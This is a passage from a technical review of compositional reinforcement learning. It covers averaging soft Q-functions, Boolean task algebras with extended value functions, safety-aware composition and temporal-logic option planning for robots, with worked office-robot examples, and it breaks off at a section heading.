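Robots often need to satisfy several requirements at once, such as reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) define the combined task's reward as the average of the two tasks' rewards and approximate its soft Q-function by averaging the two tasks' soft Q-functions. The resulting policy is proportional to the square root of the product of the two tasks' policies, π₁ · π₂, so it favours actions that have a reasonable probability under both.

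Suppose a robot must choose among three one-way corridors. Their values are (10, 6, 0) for the coffee task and (0, 6, 10) for the mail task. The average is (5, 6, 5), so the middle corridor has the highest average value, although neither policy would choose it. If that corridor leads to a service desk with both coffee and mail, it is the right choice.

Now suppose the middle corridor forks instead. One branch has coffee worth 6, the other has mail worth 6, and the robot cannot turn back. The corridor's value is still 6 under each task, so the average is still (5, 6, 5). But the robot can collect only one item, which is worth 3 under the averaged reward, so the side corridors, at 5, are better. The average is too high for the middle corridor because the robot would have to follow both the coffee policy and the mail policy at the fork to earn 6.

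Haarnoja and colleagues bound this error using the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies:

D(s) = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a | s) · π₂(a | s) )

It is 0 if the policies are identical in state s and infinite if they have no action in common. At temperature 1, the optimal value Q* for the averaged reward satisfies

Q_avg ≥ Q* ≥ Q_avg − C, where C(s, a) = γ E[ D(s′) + max C(s′, a′) ]

C has the form of a value function whose reward is the divergence, so it measures the most disagreement the robot could meet after the action. At the fork, D is 4.62. Without discounting, the value of the middle corridor must therefore lie between 1.38 and 6. The exact value is 3.69, which is 3 from the item plus an entropy bonus of 0.69 for choosing a branch at random.

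A second theorem bounds how much the robot loses by following the combined policy, in terms of the values of C along its route. Haarnoja and colleagues consider this bound "likely quite loose". The bound gives no guarantee for two deterministic policies that differ, because their divergence is infinite.

The average, like any weighted sum of rewards, is also not a true "and". Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it as an approximation to conjunction, and their extended value functions make conjunction exact for goal-reaching tasks.

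### Pushing cylinders and stacking Lego

In a simulation, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a cylinder to a given horizontal or vertical position, with the other coordinate left free. They then combined pairs of these skills to push the cylinder to a single point. The table gives the average final distance from the target, where neighbouring targets are 1 unit apart. DDPG learns a deterministic policy, and NAF restricts the Q-function to a quadratic function of the action.

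| Target | Soft Q, trained directly | Soft Q, combined | DDPG, combined | NAF, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Combining soft Q-functions worked about as well as training on the combined task. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that randomness makes skills easier to combine, since each of the other methods was best on one target. The researchers still had to train a network for each combination, because with continuous actions the robot needs one to pick actions according to the averaged Q-function. This training was quick and used only stored data.

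They also trained one policy for two hours to stack Lego blocks with a real Sawyer robot arm, and a second policy to move the arm towards the target block while avoiding an obstacle. They then ran these two policies and the combined policy ten times each with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. These two skills are a favourable case for combination because many routes to the block suit both.

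### Correcting the average

Haarnoja and colleagues asked whether a correction could remove the error in the average. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derive one. For the reward b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, with b between 0 and 1, the optimal soft Q-function is exactly

Q* = b·Q₁ + (1 − b)·Q₂ − C_b

C_b(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)ᵇ · π₂(a′ | s′)¹⁻ᵇ · exp(−C_b(s′, a′)/α) ]

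The proof applies the soft Bellman update repeatedly, starting from the weighted average with C_b = 0, and shows that each update preserves the formula's form. Since the updates converge to the optimal Q-function, the formula holds in the limit. The formula does not require deterministic transitions or rewards only in terminal states.

At the fork, the correction is 2.31, which lowers the middle corridor's value from 6 to the exact value of 3.69. At temperature 1, the probability that the robot enters this corridor falls from 58% to 12%. With the service desk, there is no later disagreement, so the correction is 0.

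The agent has to learn C_b before it can use the formula. Hunt and colleagues train one network C(s, a, b) for each pair of skills, so ten skills would require 45 networks. Each network covers all values of b. Training reuses experience from the original tasks and, unlike training successor features, does not require recording every task's reward at each step. After training, the agent can handle any weighting of the pair zero-shot. The formula extends to three or more skills, but the correction then depends on more weights and is harder to estimate.

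Their grid-world tests cover three situations. When the two tasks were compatible, such as going left and going up, averaging worked well, but generalized policy improvement did not consistently achieve both. When the tasks were going left and going right, generalized policy improvement did well, but averaging produced a policy that did not settle on a direction. Both methods failed on a "tricky" pair, where each task gave a reward of 1 in its own corner and both gave 0.75 in the opposite corner. The shared corner is best for the averaged reward (0.75 against 0.5), but both original policies go elsewhere. The corrected Q-function was optimal in all three situations.

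The corrected method also found the shared reward when it used learned networks to control a simulated point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged robot. The average failed on these tasks. Generalized policy improvement largely succeeded with the ball and the four-legged robot, so the correction was not always necessary. A network that took b as an input and directly learned the combined Q-function worked for the point mass but not for the four-legged robot.

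Hunt and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation. It learns the correction only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weightings. They concede that the assumptions behind this scaling are unjustified, but it worked almost as well as the full method except with the point mass, where performance recovered once they kept the estimate from falling below the value given by generalized policy improvement.

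### Bounds for other combinations

The same idea works for any function f that combines rewards. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the combined task's optimal soft Q-function equals f(Q₁, Q₂, …) plus a correction K. This correction is the optimal soft Q-function of another task, so an ordinary algorithm can learn it. In a small maze, K for an "or" task converged much faster than the full Q-function learned from scratch. But K depends on f, so the agent has to learn it again for each new kind of combination.

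Without any further learning, the old Q-functions still limit what the new one can be. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, give these bounds, which hold with or without an entropy term, for random transitions and for rewards in any state:

| New reward at each step | Bound on the new optimal Q-function |
|---|---|
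| the largest rₖ ("or") | at least the largest Qₖ |
| the smallest rₖ ("and") | at most the smallest Qₖ |
| −r ("not") | at least −Q |
| weighted average of the rₖ | at most the same average of the Qₖ |

The reasons are easiest to see without entropy. In the "or" task, the agent can follow any of the old policies and earn at least its old reward. In the "and" task, the reward at each step is no higher than in any of the separate tasks. In the "not" task, following the old policy earns exactly −Q, and the best policy earns at least that much.

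More generally, f(Q) is a lower bound if f is convex and satisfies f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y), f(γx) ≤ γf(x), and f(max_a Q(s, a)) ≤ max_a f(Q(s, a)). It is an upper bound if f is concave and the inequalities are reversed. In deterministic environments, f need not be convex or concave.

A valid bound can still be far from the true value. For "coffee and mail" at the fork, the minimum gives the middle corridor a value of 6, but no branch gives a reward for both items, so the true value without entropy is 0. For "not", suppose reaching a plant is worth 0.9 to a robot several steps away. The bound then guarantees only that avoiding the plant is worth at least −0.9, but the robot could earn 0 by staying away.

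The bounds can still help an agent learn the new task. If its estimate for an "or" task falls below the largest old Q-value, the estimate must be too low. The program can then raise it to the bound ("hard clipping") or add a penalty to the training loss ("soft clipping"). Adamczyk and colleagues tested this on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent could earn rewards along the left or the bottom edge. Clipping improved performance and made training less variable, and soft clipping eliminated violations of the bound fastest. But the test was easy because either of the old policies already solved the new task.

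A companion paper needs no particular combining function. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, start from any estimate Q of the new task's values, with V the corresponding state values, and compute its error in the Bellman equation:

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, a)

The optimal value then satisfies

r + γ( E[V(s′)] + min Δ/(1 − γ) ) ≤ Q* ≤ r + γ( E[V(s′)] + max Δ/(1 − γ) )

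The minimum and maximum are taken over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and errors between −0.1 and 0.2, the two bounds are 29.7 apart, so a rough estimate gives only loose bounds. With an entropy term, the gap closes as the estimate improves. The paper also proves that clipping to valid bounds does not change the solution the updates converge to.

Clipping sped up learning in a maze and in MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. In MountainCar, the program took the minimum and maximum over a batch of stored experience, so the bounds were approximate. Both experiments derived the bounds from the agent's current estimates, so they do not measure the benefit of reusing skills learned on earlier tasks.

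## When do "and", "or" and "not" on tasks carry over exactly to value functions?

Taking the larger of two Q-values gives an exact solution for "or" if transitions are deterministic and the tasks differ only in their rewards at terminal states. Under the same assumptions, Nangue Tasse and colleagues make "and" and "not" exact too by giving the value function the intended goal as an extra argument. Their Boolean task algebra covers only tasks in which the agent must reach any one of certain places and stop there.

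### Tasks that differ only at the goals

The terminal states are the goals, and an episode ends at any of them, even one that the current task does not reward. Tasks differ only in the reward they give for reaching each goal. As before, there is no discounting.

In an example office with four goals, each step gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching a goal gives 2 if the task includes that goal and −0.1 if it does not.

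| Goal | What is there | Steps from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | mail | 3 |
| g2 | coffee and mail | 5 |
| g3 | coffee | 2 |
| g4 | a plant | 1 |

The coffee task rewards g2 and g3, and the mail task rewards g1 and g2. "Or" takes the larger of the two tasks' rewards at each goal, and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" subtracts a task's reward at each goal from the sum of the two possible goal rewards, here 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so it swaps 2 and −0.1.

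Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these operators obey all the laws of Boolean logic if goals have only two possible rewards. A third value would break the law that no goal satisfies "M and not M". If a goal were worth 1 under M, for example, it would be worth 0.9 under "not M" and also 0.9 under "M and not M". Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), treats such graded tasks with a De Morgan algebra, a weaker system that does not include that law.

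### Why the minimum of ordinary Q-functions fails

An ordinary Q-function gives the value of the best goal the agent can still reach, but not which goal that is. Suppose the robot stands between two one-way doors. The left door leads to the coffee machine (g3) and the mail room (g1), and the right door leads to the desk that has both coffee and mail (g2).

| First move | Coffee task | Mail task | Smaller value |
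|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| right | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The minimum favours the left door because that door has a high value in both tasks, but the high values come from different goals, and no goal behind the door has both items. The minimum would also fail without the doors. If the coffee machine and the mail room are off the same corridor, the robot goes there and then paces back and forth forever, because the final step into either goal has a low value in one of the tasks.

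### The extended value function

The remedy is to learn a separate value for each intended goal g, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else:

r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_min if s is a goal other than g, and r(s, a) otherwise

Q̄(s, g, a) = r̄(s, g, a) + max Q̄(s′, g, a′)

The penalty r̄_min must be at most (r_min − r_max) · D, where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards and D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. If r_min − r_max is −2.1 and D is 20, the penalty must be at most −42. In practice, a programmer can use the lowest number the computer can store. For each action, the maximum of Q̄ over all goals is the ordinary Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

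Because of the penalty, the agent learns a route to every goal, including unrewarded ones. In the coffee task, the plant is worth only −0.1, but when the intended goal is the plant, ending at the coffee machine would cost far more. The agent therefore learns the shortest route to the plant, and it learns the same route in every other task. If W is the reward collected on the way, then for every task M and every goal the agent can still reach,

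Q̄_M(s, g, a) = W(s, g, a) + r_M(g)

Only the last term depends on the task. The operators on value functions are the same as those on rewards, and the proof that they give the right result takes three lines:

max(W + r₁, W + r₂) = W + max(r₁, r₂)

min(W + r₁, W + r₂) = W + min(r₁, r₂)

(W + r_all) + (W + r_none) − (W + r₁) = W + (r_all + r_none − r₁)

r_all and r_none are the reward functions for the task that rewards every goal and the task that rewards none. Combining learned value functions gives exactly the value function the agent would have learned from the combined task. This result also holds when goal rewards are graded, although the full set of Boolean laws does not.

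The table gives the value of heading for each goal from the robot's position in the office.

| Task | g1 (mail) | g2 (both) | g3 (coffee) | g4 (plant) | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | g4 |
| No goal | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | g4 |
| Coffee | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 | g3 |
| Mail | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | g1 |
| Coffee and mail | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | g2 |
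| Coffee or mail | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 | g3 |
| Not coffee | 1.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | g4 |
| One but not both | 1.7 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | g3 |

For "coffee and mail", the minimum is 1.5 for g2 and negative everywhere else, so the robot goes to the desk that has both.

### Four rooms and a video game

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra in a grid of four connected rooms with a goal at the centre of each. An episode ended only when the agent chose to stay at a goal. After every step, a modified form of Q-learning updated the values for all the goals the agent had found so far. The agent learned two base tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room. Together, these tasks distinguish all four goals, so "and", "or" and "not" produced all 16 possible tasks from them.

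In general, K suitable base tasks give 2 to the power 2ᴷ tasks, while "or" alone gives 2ᴷ − 1. With 40 goals, six base tasks are enough for the full algebra, compared with 40 for "or" alone. However, each extended value function takes more samples to learn than an ordinary one, by a roughly constant factor in these experiments.

The composed policies were optimal when the assumptions held. The researchers then relaxed the assumptions, for example by adding a reward for being near goals or by no longer ending the episode at other tasks' goals. For most of the 16 tasks, the policies stayed optimal or very close to optimal.

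The other test used van Niekerk and colleagues' video game of coloured shapes. A neural network received an 84 × 84 image of the game and a second image showing the intended goal. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, and objects that were only one of the two. It also did well in a variant where objects were placed randomly and touching a desired object ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the network's errors to matter far more than violated assumptions.

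The agent had already practised reaching blue squares during both base tasks, because training updates the values for every goal it has found, whatever the current task. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could select the right objects from a description, but not that it could handle a combination of colour and shape it had never met.

### Two value functions are enough

Each goal's column in the table above contains only two different numbers. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this is always so when goals have two possible rewards:

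Q̄_M(s, g, a) = Q̄_all(s, g, a) if task M rewards g, and Q̄_none(s, g, a) otherwise

The proof uses the equation Q̄ = W + r. The route term W is the same in every task, and r_M(g) equals the reward in either the "every goal" task or the "no goal" task. If the agent cannot reach g, the same penalty applies in every task, so the value is the same too.

An agent can therefore do the logic on sets of goals instead of on value functions. "And" becomes an intersection, "or" a union and "not" a complement. For example, "coffee and mail" is the intersection of {g2, g3} and {g1, g2}, which is {g2}, so the agent copies the values for g2 from Q̄_all and those for the other goals from Q̄_none. With 16 goals, the original method learns four base tasks plus the "every goal" and "no goal" tasks, which "not" requires. The new method needs only the last two. Any two tasks that reward complementary sets of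 goals would also work, such as "coffee" and "not coffee".

Even the second function adds little, because by the same equation the two functions differ by exactly 2.1, the gap between the two goal rewards, wherever the agent can still reach the goal. The agent has to learn how much reward it loses getting from each state to each goal.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) with pointing out, in *Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition*, that optimal extended value functions take only two forms, though without working out how this simplifies composition. Nangue Tasse's thesis shows that the algebra of value functions has the same structure as the algebra of sets of goals. Skill machines, which apply the algebra to temporal tasks, already used only two trained functions but still combined them with minimum and maximum operations.

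Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in four environments:

- **Grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals.** Both methods reached the optimal policy, but the two-function method got there with less training per function. The researchers suggest that taking the minimum or maximum of half-trained functions mixes good and bad entries, while copying keeps the values for each goal together.
- **The video game.** The original method needed less training per function but had four functions to train instead of two, so it needed more training in total. Final performance was similar.
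- **An office grid and a simulated robot with continuous controls.** These tests used skill machines. Learning extra base tasks brought no better performance, and copying made composition faster.

The office, robot and video game results come from only two or three training runs each, but they agree with the theorem.

### What the algebra composes

Under the goal-set result, each task corresponds to a set of acceptable goals. Two base tasks can distinguish four goals, which have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, giving the 16 tasks. The agent has learned to reach every goal separately, so once the logical expression specifies which goals are acceptable, it goes to the one with the highest value. This avoids training on each subset, of which there are about a trillion for 40 goals. But the agent must still learn about all 40 goals, and Q̄ has an entry for each combination of state, goal and action. With 100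 states, 40 goals and five actions, that is 20,000 entries, compared with 500 for an ordinary Q-function.

The operators also express less than the same words do in a temporal formula. "Coffee and mail" requires one place that has both, so the algebra cannot send a robot to the coffee machine and then to the mail room. If no place in the office had both, the minimum of the two values would be negative at every goal, and the robot would walk to the plant, the nearest goal, as the least bad option. If tasks are represented as sets of goals, a program can detect this in advance because the intersection is empty.

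To make the robot collect two items in different places, a designer can include what the robot is carrying in the state and treat "has coffee and mail" as a goal. The robot then has to learn to reach that goal during training, because the algebra cannot combine two one-stop routes into a two-stop route.

Within these limits, extended value functions are useful for more than Boolean expressions. Nangue Tasse's thesis calls them world value functions and lets every state serve as a goal. In the four-rooms grid, an agent that had learned one such function could solve a new task once it knew the reward for ending in each cell. Learning the exact values took more samples than learning those of an ordinary Q-function. But in a task where a robot arm packs objects into a bin, the agent behaved well sooner, perhaps because aiming for particular goals made it explore more effectively. *Composition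 and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, extends the theory to more general logical structures and tests it on a task with continuous controls.

### Learning tasks over a lifetime

A user may not supply a logical expression at all. The 2022 work considers an agent that meets one task after another and has to find out from the rewards which goals each one calls for. Its algorithm, SOPGOL, works as follows:

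1. The agent records a 1 for each goal that turns out to be rewarded and a 0 for each other goal.
2. For each rewarded goal, a program writes an "and" of all the stored tasks, negating those that do not reward that goal. It joins these with "or".
3. If the resulting expression matches the record, the agent acts on the composed value function and learns nothing new.
4. Otherwise it trains a new value function and stores it. During this training it acts on the larger of the composed and the new values, so old skills help from the start.

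Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the number of stored skills lies between log₂ n (rounded up) and n, where n is the number of goals. With 40 goals, there are about a trillion tasks and between 6 and 40 stored skills. The goal-set result shows that two skills would be enough.

The thesis reports tests in a room with 15 possible objects: boxes, balls and keys in five colours. After learning four base tasks that distinguish all the objects, the agent identified each of three test tasks as one it could compose, and it performed well from the start. A standard deep Q-learning agent had to learn each one from scratch. In another test, the stored skills covered only keys and three of the colours, so they could not single out a yellow box. The agent narrowed the target down to yellow objects that were not keys, which gave it a head start over the standard agent, and then learned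 the rest of the task. These results average only four runs per task, and Nangue Tasse describes them as demonstrations of the theory.

### How errors carry over

Learned value functions are never exact. If every stored function is within ε of the truth, a minimum or maximum of them is also within ε. The original rule for "not" adds two functions and subtracts a third, so its result can be off by 3ε, and a long expression can incur this error repeatedly. Nangue Tasse's thesis introduces a different rule for "not" that adds no error. Copying values according to sets of goals also avoids the problem.

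For deterministic environments, the thesis bounds the error in the composed values by ε if the expression matches the new task. If it does not match, the bound rises by 2.1 in the office example, which is the full difference in reward between a rewarded and an unrewarded goal.

With random transitions and a discount factor γ, the bound is on the loss from following the composed policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [(x + y) · (r_max − r_min) + ε]

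Here x is 0 if the expression matches the task and 1 otherwise, and y is 0 if the task has a single desired goal and 1 if it has several. With γ = 0.99 and the rewards from the office, a task with several desired goals has a bound of at least 420. Values in that office lie between −10 and 2, so no policy can lose more than 12. The bound is informative only if x and y are both 0, in which case it is 200ε. This is the case for "coffee and mail" with one suitable desk.

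### Random transitions

The bound is so weak for several goals because the equation Q̄ = W + r does not hold when transitions are random. An agent that may slip towards either of two goals should behave differently if both are acceptable than if only one is, so the best route to a goal depends on the values of the other goals.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an extreme case in which a robot chooses a single action. Each non-empty set of goals has its own action, which takes the robot to a random member of that set. An action for k goals carries a penalty of 0.5/k², so less precise actions have a smaller penalty. Reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other goal gives 0. The table gives expected returns for three of the actions.

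| Action leads to | Desired: coffee | Desired: coffee or mail | Desired: coffee, mail or tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| coffee or mail, at random | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| coffee, mail or tea, at random | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The best action is always the one whose set matches the desired goals exactly. A larger set risks an unwanted goal, and a smaller one incurs a larger penalty for no benefit. With n goals, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and each needs a different action. The paper concludes that no method that combines the value functions of a small number of policies can always be optimal.

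With the extended value function, the action that leads to either coffee or mail incurs the large penalty half the time when the intended goal is coffee. For the task "coffee or mail", the composed policy therefore chooses an action that always leads to the same one of the two, and earns 0.50 instead of 0.88.

This is a worst case, and it requires exponentially many actions. A robot that can only move in four directions or stay in place has at most five best actions in any one state, though its policy across many states can still differ between sets of goals.

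Tests in which the robot sometimes slips are less discouraging. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave the robot in the four-rooms grid some probability of moving in an unintended direction and found that composed policies stayed optimal or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tried slip probabilities of up to 0.5 with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both composition methods stayed near the optimum at low probabilities. At 0.5, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

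They attribute the difference between the methods to "not". With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the original method's average return was 0.2 lower than the two-function method's on tasks whose expressions contained few negations. On tasks where over 80% of the terms were negated, it was 2.3 lower, a gap larger than the reward for reaching a goal. There were very few tasks at either extreme, but the gap also grew steadily in between. The methods did equally well in the video game, where only one of the five test tasks used "not".

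In both grid experiments, the robot could slip when it moved but not when it chose to stay. A slip could push it off its route but could not make it end an episode at the wrong goal, as can happen in the counterexample. The composed policy also chooses its goal again at every step, so after a slip it can switch to a closer one. The good results may not extend to a robot that can end an episode at a wrong goal by accident.

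### "Not" does not mean "avoid"

In the office, "not coffee" sends the robot to the plant, because the task only requires that it end somewhere without coffee. "Coffee and not plant" likewise requires only that the robot end somewhere with coffee and no plant, whatever route it takes. In the four-rooms grid and the original video game, the robot can pass over goals without stopping, so it may trample plants on its way. The coffee task used throughout this report, (not plant) U (coffee and …), uses "not" to forbid trampling plants along the way.

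Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, add avoidance to the algebra. They published the work in 2024 as *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*. Goals become labelled regions that the robot can cross, and the ideal route is a "pure" path, which crosses no region before the final one. If there is no pure path, they offer two alternatives:

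- A minimum-violation path crosses as few other regions as possible.
- A prioritized-safety path never crosses certain forbidden regions, and crosses as few of the others as possible.

Suppose one route to the coffee machine crosses a plant, and the only other route crosses the mail room and a meeting room. The minimum-violation path crosses the plant, since that is one violation instead of two. The prioritized-safety path for "coffee and not plant" goes through the mail room and the meeting room.

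The rewards that produce these paths form a hierarchy in which each level is worse than the last by a factor of C. This factor must exceed the length of the longest detour the robot might need, and the table uses C = 20.

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| an ordinary step | 0.1 |
| a step through a region other than the intended goal | 2 |
| a step through a forbidden region, or stopping at the intended goal when it does not satisfy the task | 40 |
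| stopping anywhere other than the intended goal | 800 |

A robot with these penalties accepts up to 18 extra steps to avoid a single step through an unwanted region.

For minimum-violation paths, Leahy and colleagues prove that all three operators still work in deterministic environments. As in the original algebra, this is because crossing a region carries the same penalty in every task, so the best route to each goal is also the same. This is also why these paths cannot reflect a stronger preference for avoiding plants than for avoiding mail rooms.

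Under prioritized safety, tasks no longer share the same best route to the coffee machine, because the route depends on what each task forbids. The agent therefore cannot compute "not plant" from "plant" and has to learn it as a separate task with its own penalties. The program then rewrites any Boolean expression so that "not" applies only to single tasks, and combines these with minimum and maximum.

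Combining two separately learned prohibitions can fail. A value function for "not plant" encodes the best routes that avoid plants, and one for "not mail room" encodes the best routes that avoid the mail room, but the best route that avoids both may be in neither. For an action off its best route, each function gives the value of taking that action and then returning to the route. The robot can therefore take a step that looks good under one function, step back because of the other, and repeat this forever, which Leahy and colleagues call chattering.

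The guarantee for prioritized safety therefore requires one of two extra conditions. The first is that the user applies only one learned prohibition at a time, which can be complex, such as "neither plant nor mail room", if the agent trained on it in advance. The second is that the agent stores extra routes for different sets of regions that it may cross at a lower penalty. Covering every case would take 2ⁿ sets for n regions (16 for four regions and about a trillion for 40), so avoidance brings back some of the growth that composition was meant to prevent.

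Leahy and colleagues also extend composition to continuous actions, where a program cannot compare every action. For each goal, their method takes the action proposed by each of the two policies, compares their values, and keeps the larger for "or" or the smaller for "and". This covers only minimum-violation paths, and the agent has to learn each negated task separately.

They demonstrated the methods in a small grid, a grid game with image input and a physics simulation with simulated lidar. In the small grid, prioritized safety often worked without chattering even when neither extra condition held. The evidence from the other two environments is weaker because it consists mainly of example routes from the best of four training runs, not success rates. The agent in the physics simulation had also trained for an extra million steps on the layout used in the demonstration. The penalties made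 learning harder, because an agent that explores at random collects large negative rewards. In the image game, the researchers trained the agent to reach goals before introducing the penalties. *Comp-LTL* (2024) uses these safety-aware policies as building blocks for planning with Büchi automata.

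## How are learned skills put in the right order for a temporal task?

An automaton can put goals in order, which Boolean operators on value functions cannot do. Learned skills bring about the events that advance the automaton, and a planner chooses a skill for each situation. A new task then needs a new automaton and a new plan, but it can use the same skills.

Most of these methods treat skills as options, such as "from anywhere, walk to the coffee machine and stop on arrival". The simplest planner requires only each option's end state and the cost of reaching it.

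### Planning the coffee task

Suppose the office robot has three options. "Careful coffee" goes around the plants, "direct coffee" tramples one, and "office" goes to the office without touching a plant. The table shows how many steps each option takes.

| From | Careful coffee | Direct coffee | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| entrance | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| office | 5 | 3 | – |
| coffee machine | – | – | 5 |

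The planner computes a value for each pair of automaton state u and place s:

V(u, s) = max over options o of [ −cost(s, o) + V(u′, s′) ]

Here s′ is the place where the option ends, and u′ is the automaton state by then. "Done" has value 0 and "failed" has value −100. Value iteration sets all other values to 0 and applies the equation repeatedly:

| Round | Start, at the entrance | Start, at the office | Has coffee, at the machine |
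|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 (office) | −5 (careful coffee) | −5 (office) |
| 2 | −8 (office) | −10 (careful coffee) | −5 (office) |
| 3 | −11 (careful coffee) | −10 (careful coffee) | −5 (office) |

At first the planner chooses to go from the entrance to the office, because the office is close and the values do not yet include the trip for coffee. By the third round, it has calculated that fetching coffee first takes 11 steps in total and going to the office first takes 13. A fourth round changes nothing. The planner never chooses "direct coffee", because it leads to "failed".

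If the user instead wants the robot to visit the office and then fetch coffee, the step counts stay the same. The planner runs again with the new automaton and finds a plan that takes 3 + 5 = 8 steps.

### One option per subgoal

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) developed this kind of planning into a general method. It divides propositions into subgoals the robot can reach, things it should avoid, and events outside its control, such as a phone call that cancels a delivery. It also splits the formula, turning the part about what must happen into the automaton and the part about what must never happen into a penalty, such as 1,000 for entering an obstacle.

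The robot learns one option per subgoal in advance. Each option can start anywhere and stops only at its subgoal, and the planner uses the option's value function as the penalty for getting there. For a new task, the planner runs value iteration over pairs of automaton state and environment state, much as in the coffee example.

Araki and colleagues prove that the resulting plan completes the task and earns as much as the best possible policy, under these conditions:

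- Every step has a finite negative reward, and the episode ends only when the task is complete.
- From every automaton state, the robot can complete the task by reaching subgoals alone.
- Each subgoal is true in exactly one environment state.
- The robot knows from the start which outside events will occur.

The first condition gives completion priority over safety. Breaking a rule carries a finite penalty and never finishing carries an infinite one, so the robot will trample a plant if there is no other way to reach the coffee. A designer can reverse the priority by ending the episode at any violation, but then the robot may never finish.

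Planning alone can handle a new order of subgoals, but a new prohibition requires retraining the options, because they learn the safety costs during training.

The experiments used a delivery grid, a simulated two-link arm and a simulated arm that packs food into a lunchbox. The tasks included fixed sequences, choices between subgoals and deliveries that might be cancelled. The planner found good plans for new tasks in 10 to 50 rounds, without further experience of the environment. A version that used Q-learning to choose among the options needed about 50 to 250 rounds. A greedy program that always chose the next subgoal that was easiest to reach needed no planning, but it did worse on tasks with a choice.

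The two-link arm violates the third condition because its subgoals are small spheres rather than single states. On this arm, an agent that learned a separate policy for each automaton state eventually earned more reward than the planner, but it needed about ten times as much training. Araki and colleagues suggest that such an agent can swing the arm through one subgoal on the way to the next. The evidence from both arms is limited because the researchers trained only one policy per task.

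### Matching old skills to new transitions

The Logical Options Framework requires a designer to choose the subgoals and prohibitions before training. LTL-Transfer, by Liu and colleagues, instead extracts skills from tasks the robot has already learned. It starts with the policies learned by LPOPL, one for each formula that can remain to be satisfied during the training tasks. The same policy can trigger different automaton transitions depending on where it starts, so LTL-Transfer runs it many times from every cell and counts the results. Each resulting option is labeled with what stays true along the way ("no coffee and no plant yet"), what is true at the end ("coffee"), and the probability of success from each cell.

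For a new task, LTL-Transfer works as follows:

1. It builds the task's automaton and deletes every transition that no option matches.
2. It finds all remaining paths to success.
3. Among the options that match the first transition of any path, it runs the one most likely to succeed from the current cell.
4. If the automaton does not change state, it discards that option and tries the next. If none remains, the robot stops and reports failure.

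Liu and colleagues tested two matching rules. Under the strict rule, every event that an option's labels allow must suit the new task. The looser rule requires only some overlap, but it rejects any option whose labels allow an event that would ruin the task. An option that avoids plants can therefore serve a task that permits them. But if the robot learned to fetch coffee when plants did not matter, it will not use that option for a coffee task that forbids touching them, even if the route happens to be clear. As a result, the robot can refuse tasks that it could have completed.

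The main experiment used 19 × 19 grids with nine types of object. After training on 50 tasks, LTL-Transfer solved over 90% of 100 challenging new tasks and all of 300 simpler ones, which no action could ruin. It never broke a rule. LTL2Action, trained on the same 50 tasks, broke rules about as often as a random policy. But its network has to learn what the operators mean, and 50 formulas are very few for that, so the comparison mainly shows that LTL-Transfer needs less training data.

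The robot solved many more tasks with the looser matching rule than with the strict one. When its moves went wrong with probability 0.4, success fell by only about 3%.

LTL-Transfer also directed Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a room divided into 31 cells. The method learned skills from 20 tasks and transferred them to 100 new ones, 50 of which were run on the robot. It learned only where to go, and existing software handled the walking and grasping.

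The program picks the option most likely to succeed, however long its route. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the result is optimal, and they leave the search for optimal solutions to future work.

### A Boolean skill for each automaton state

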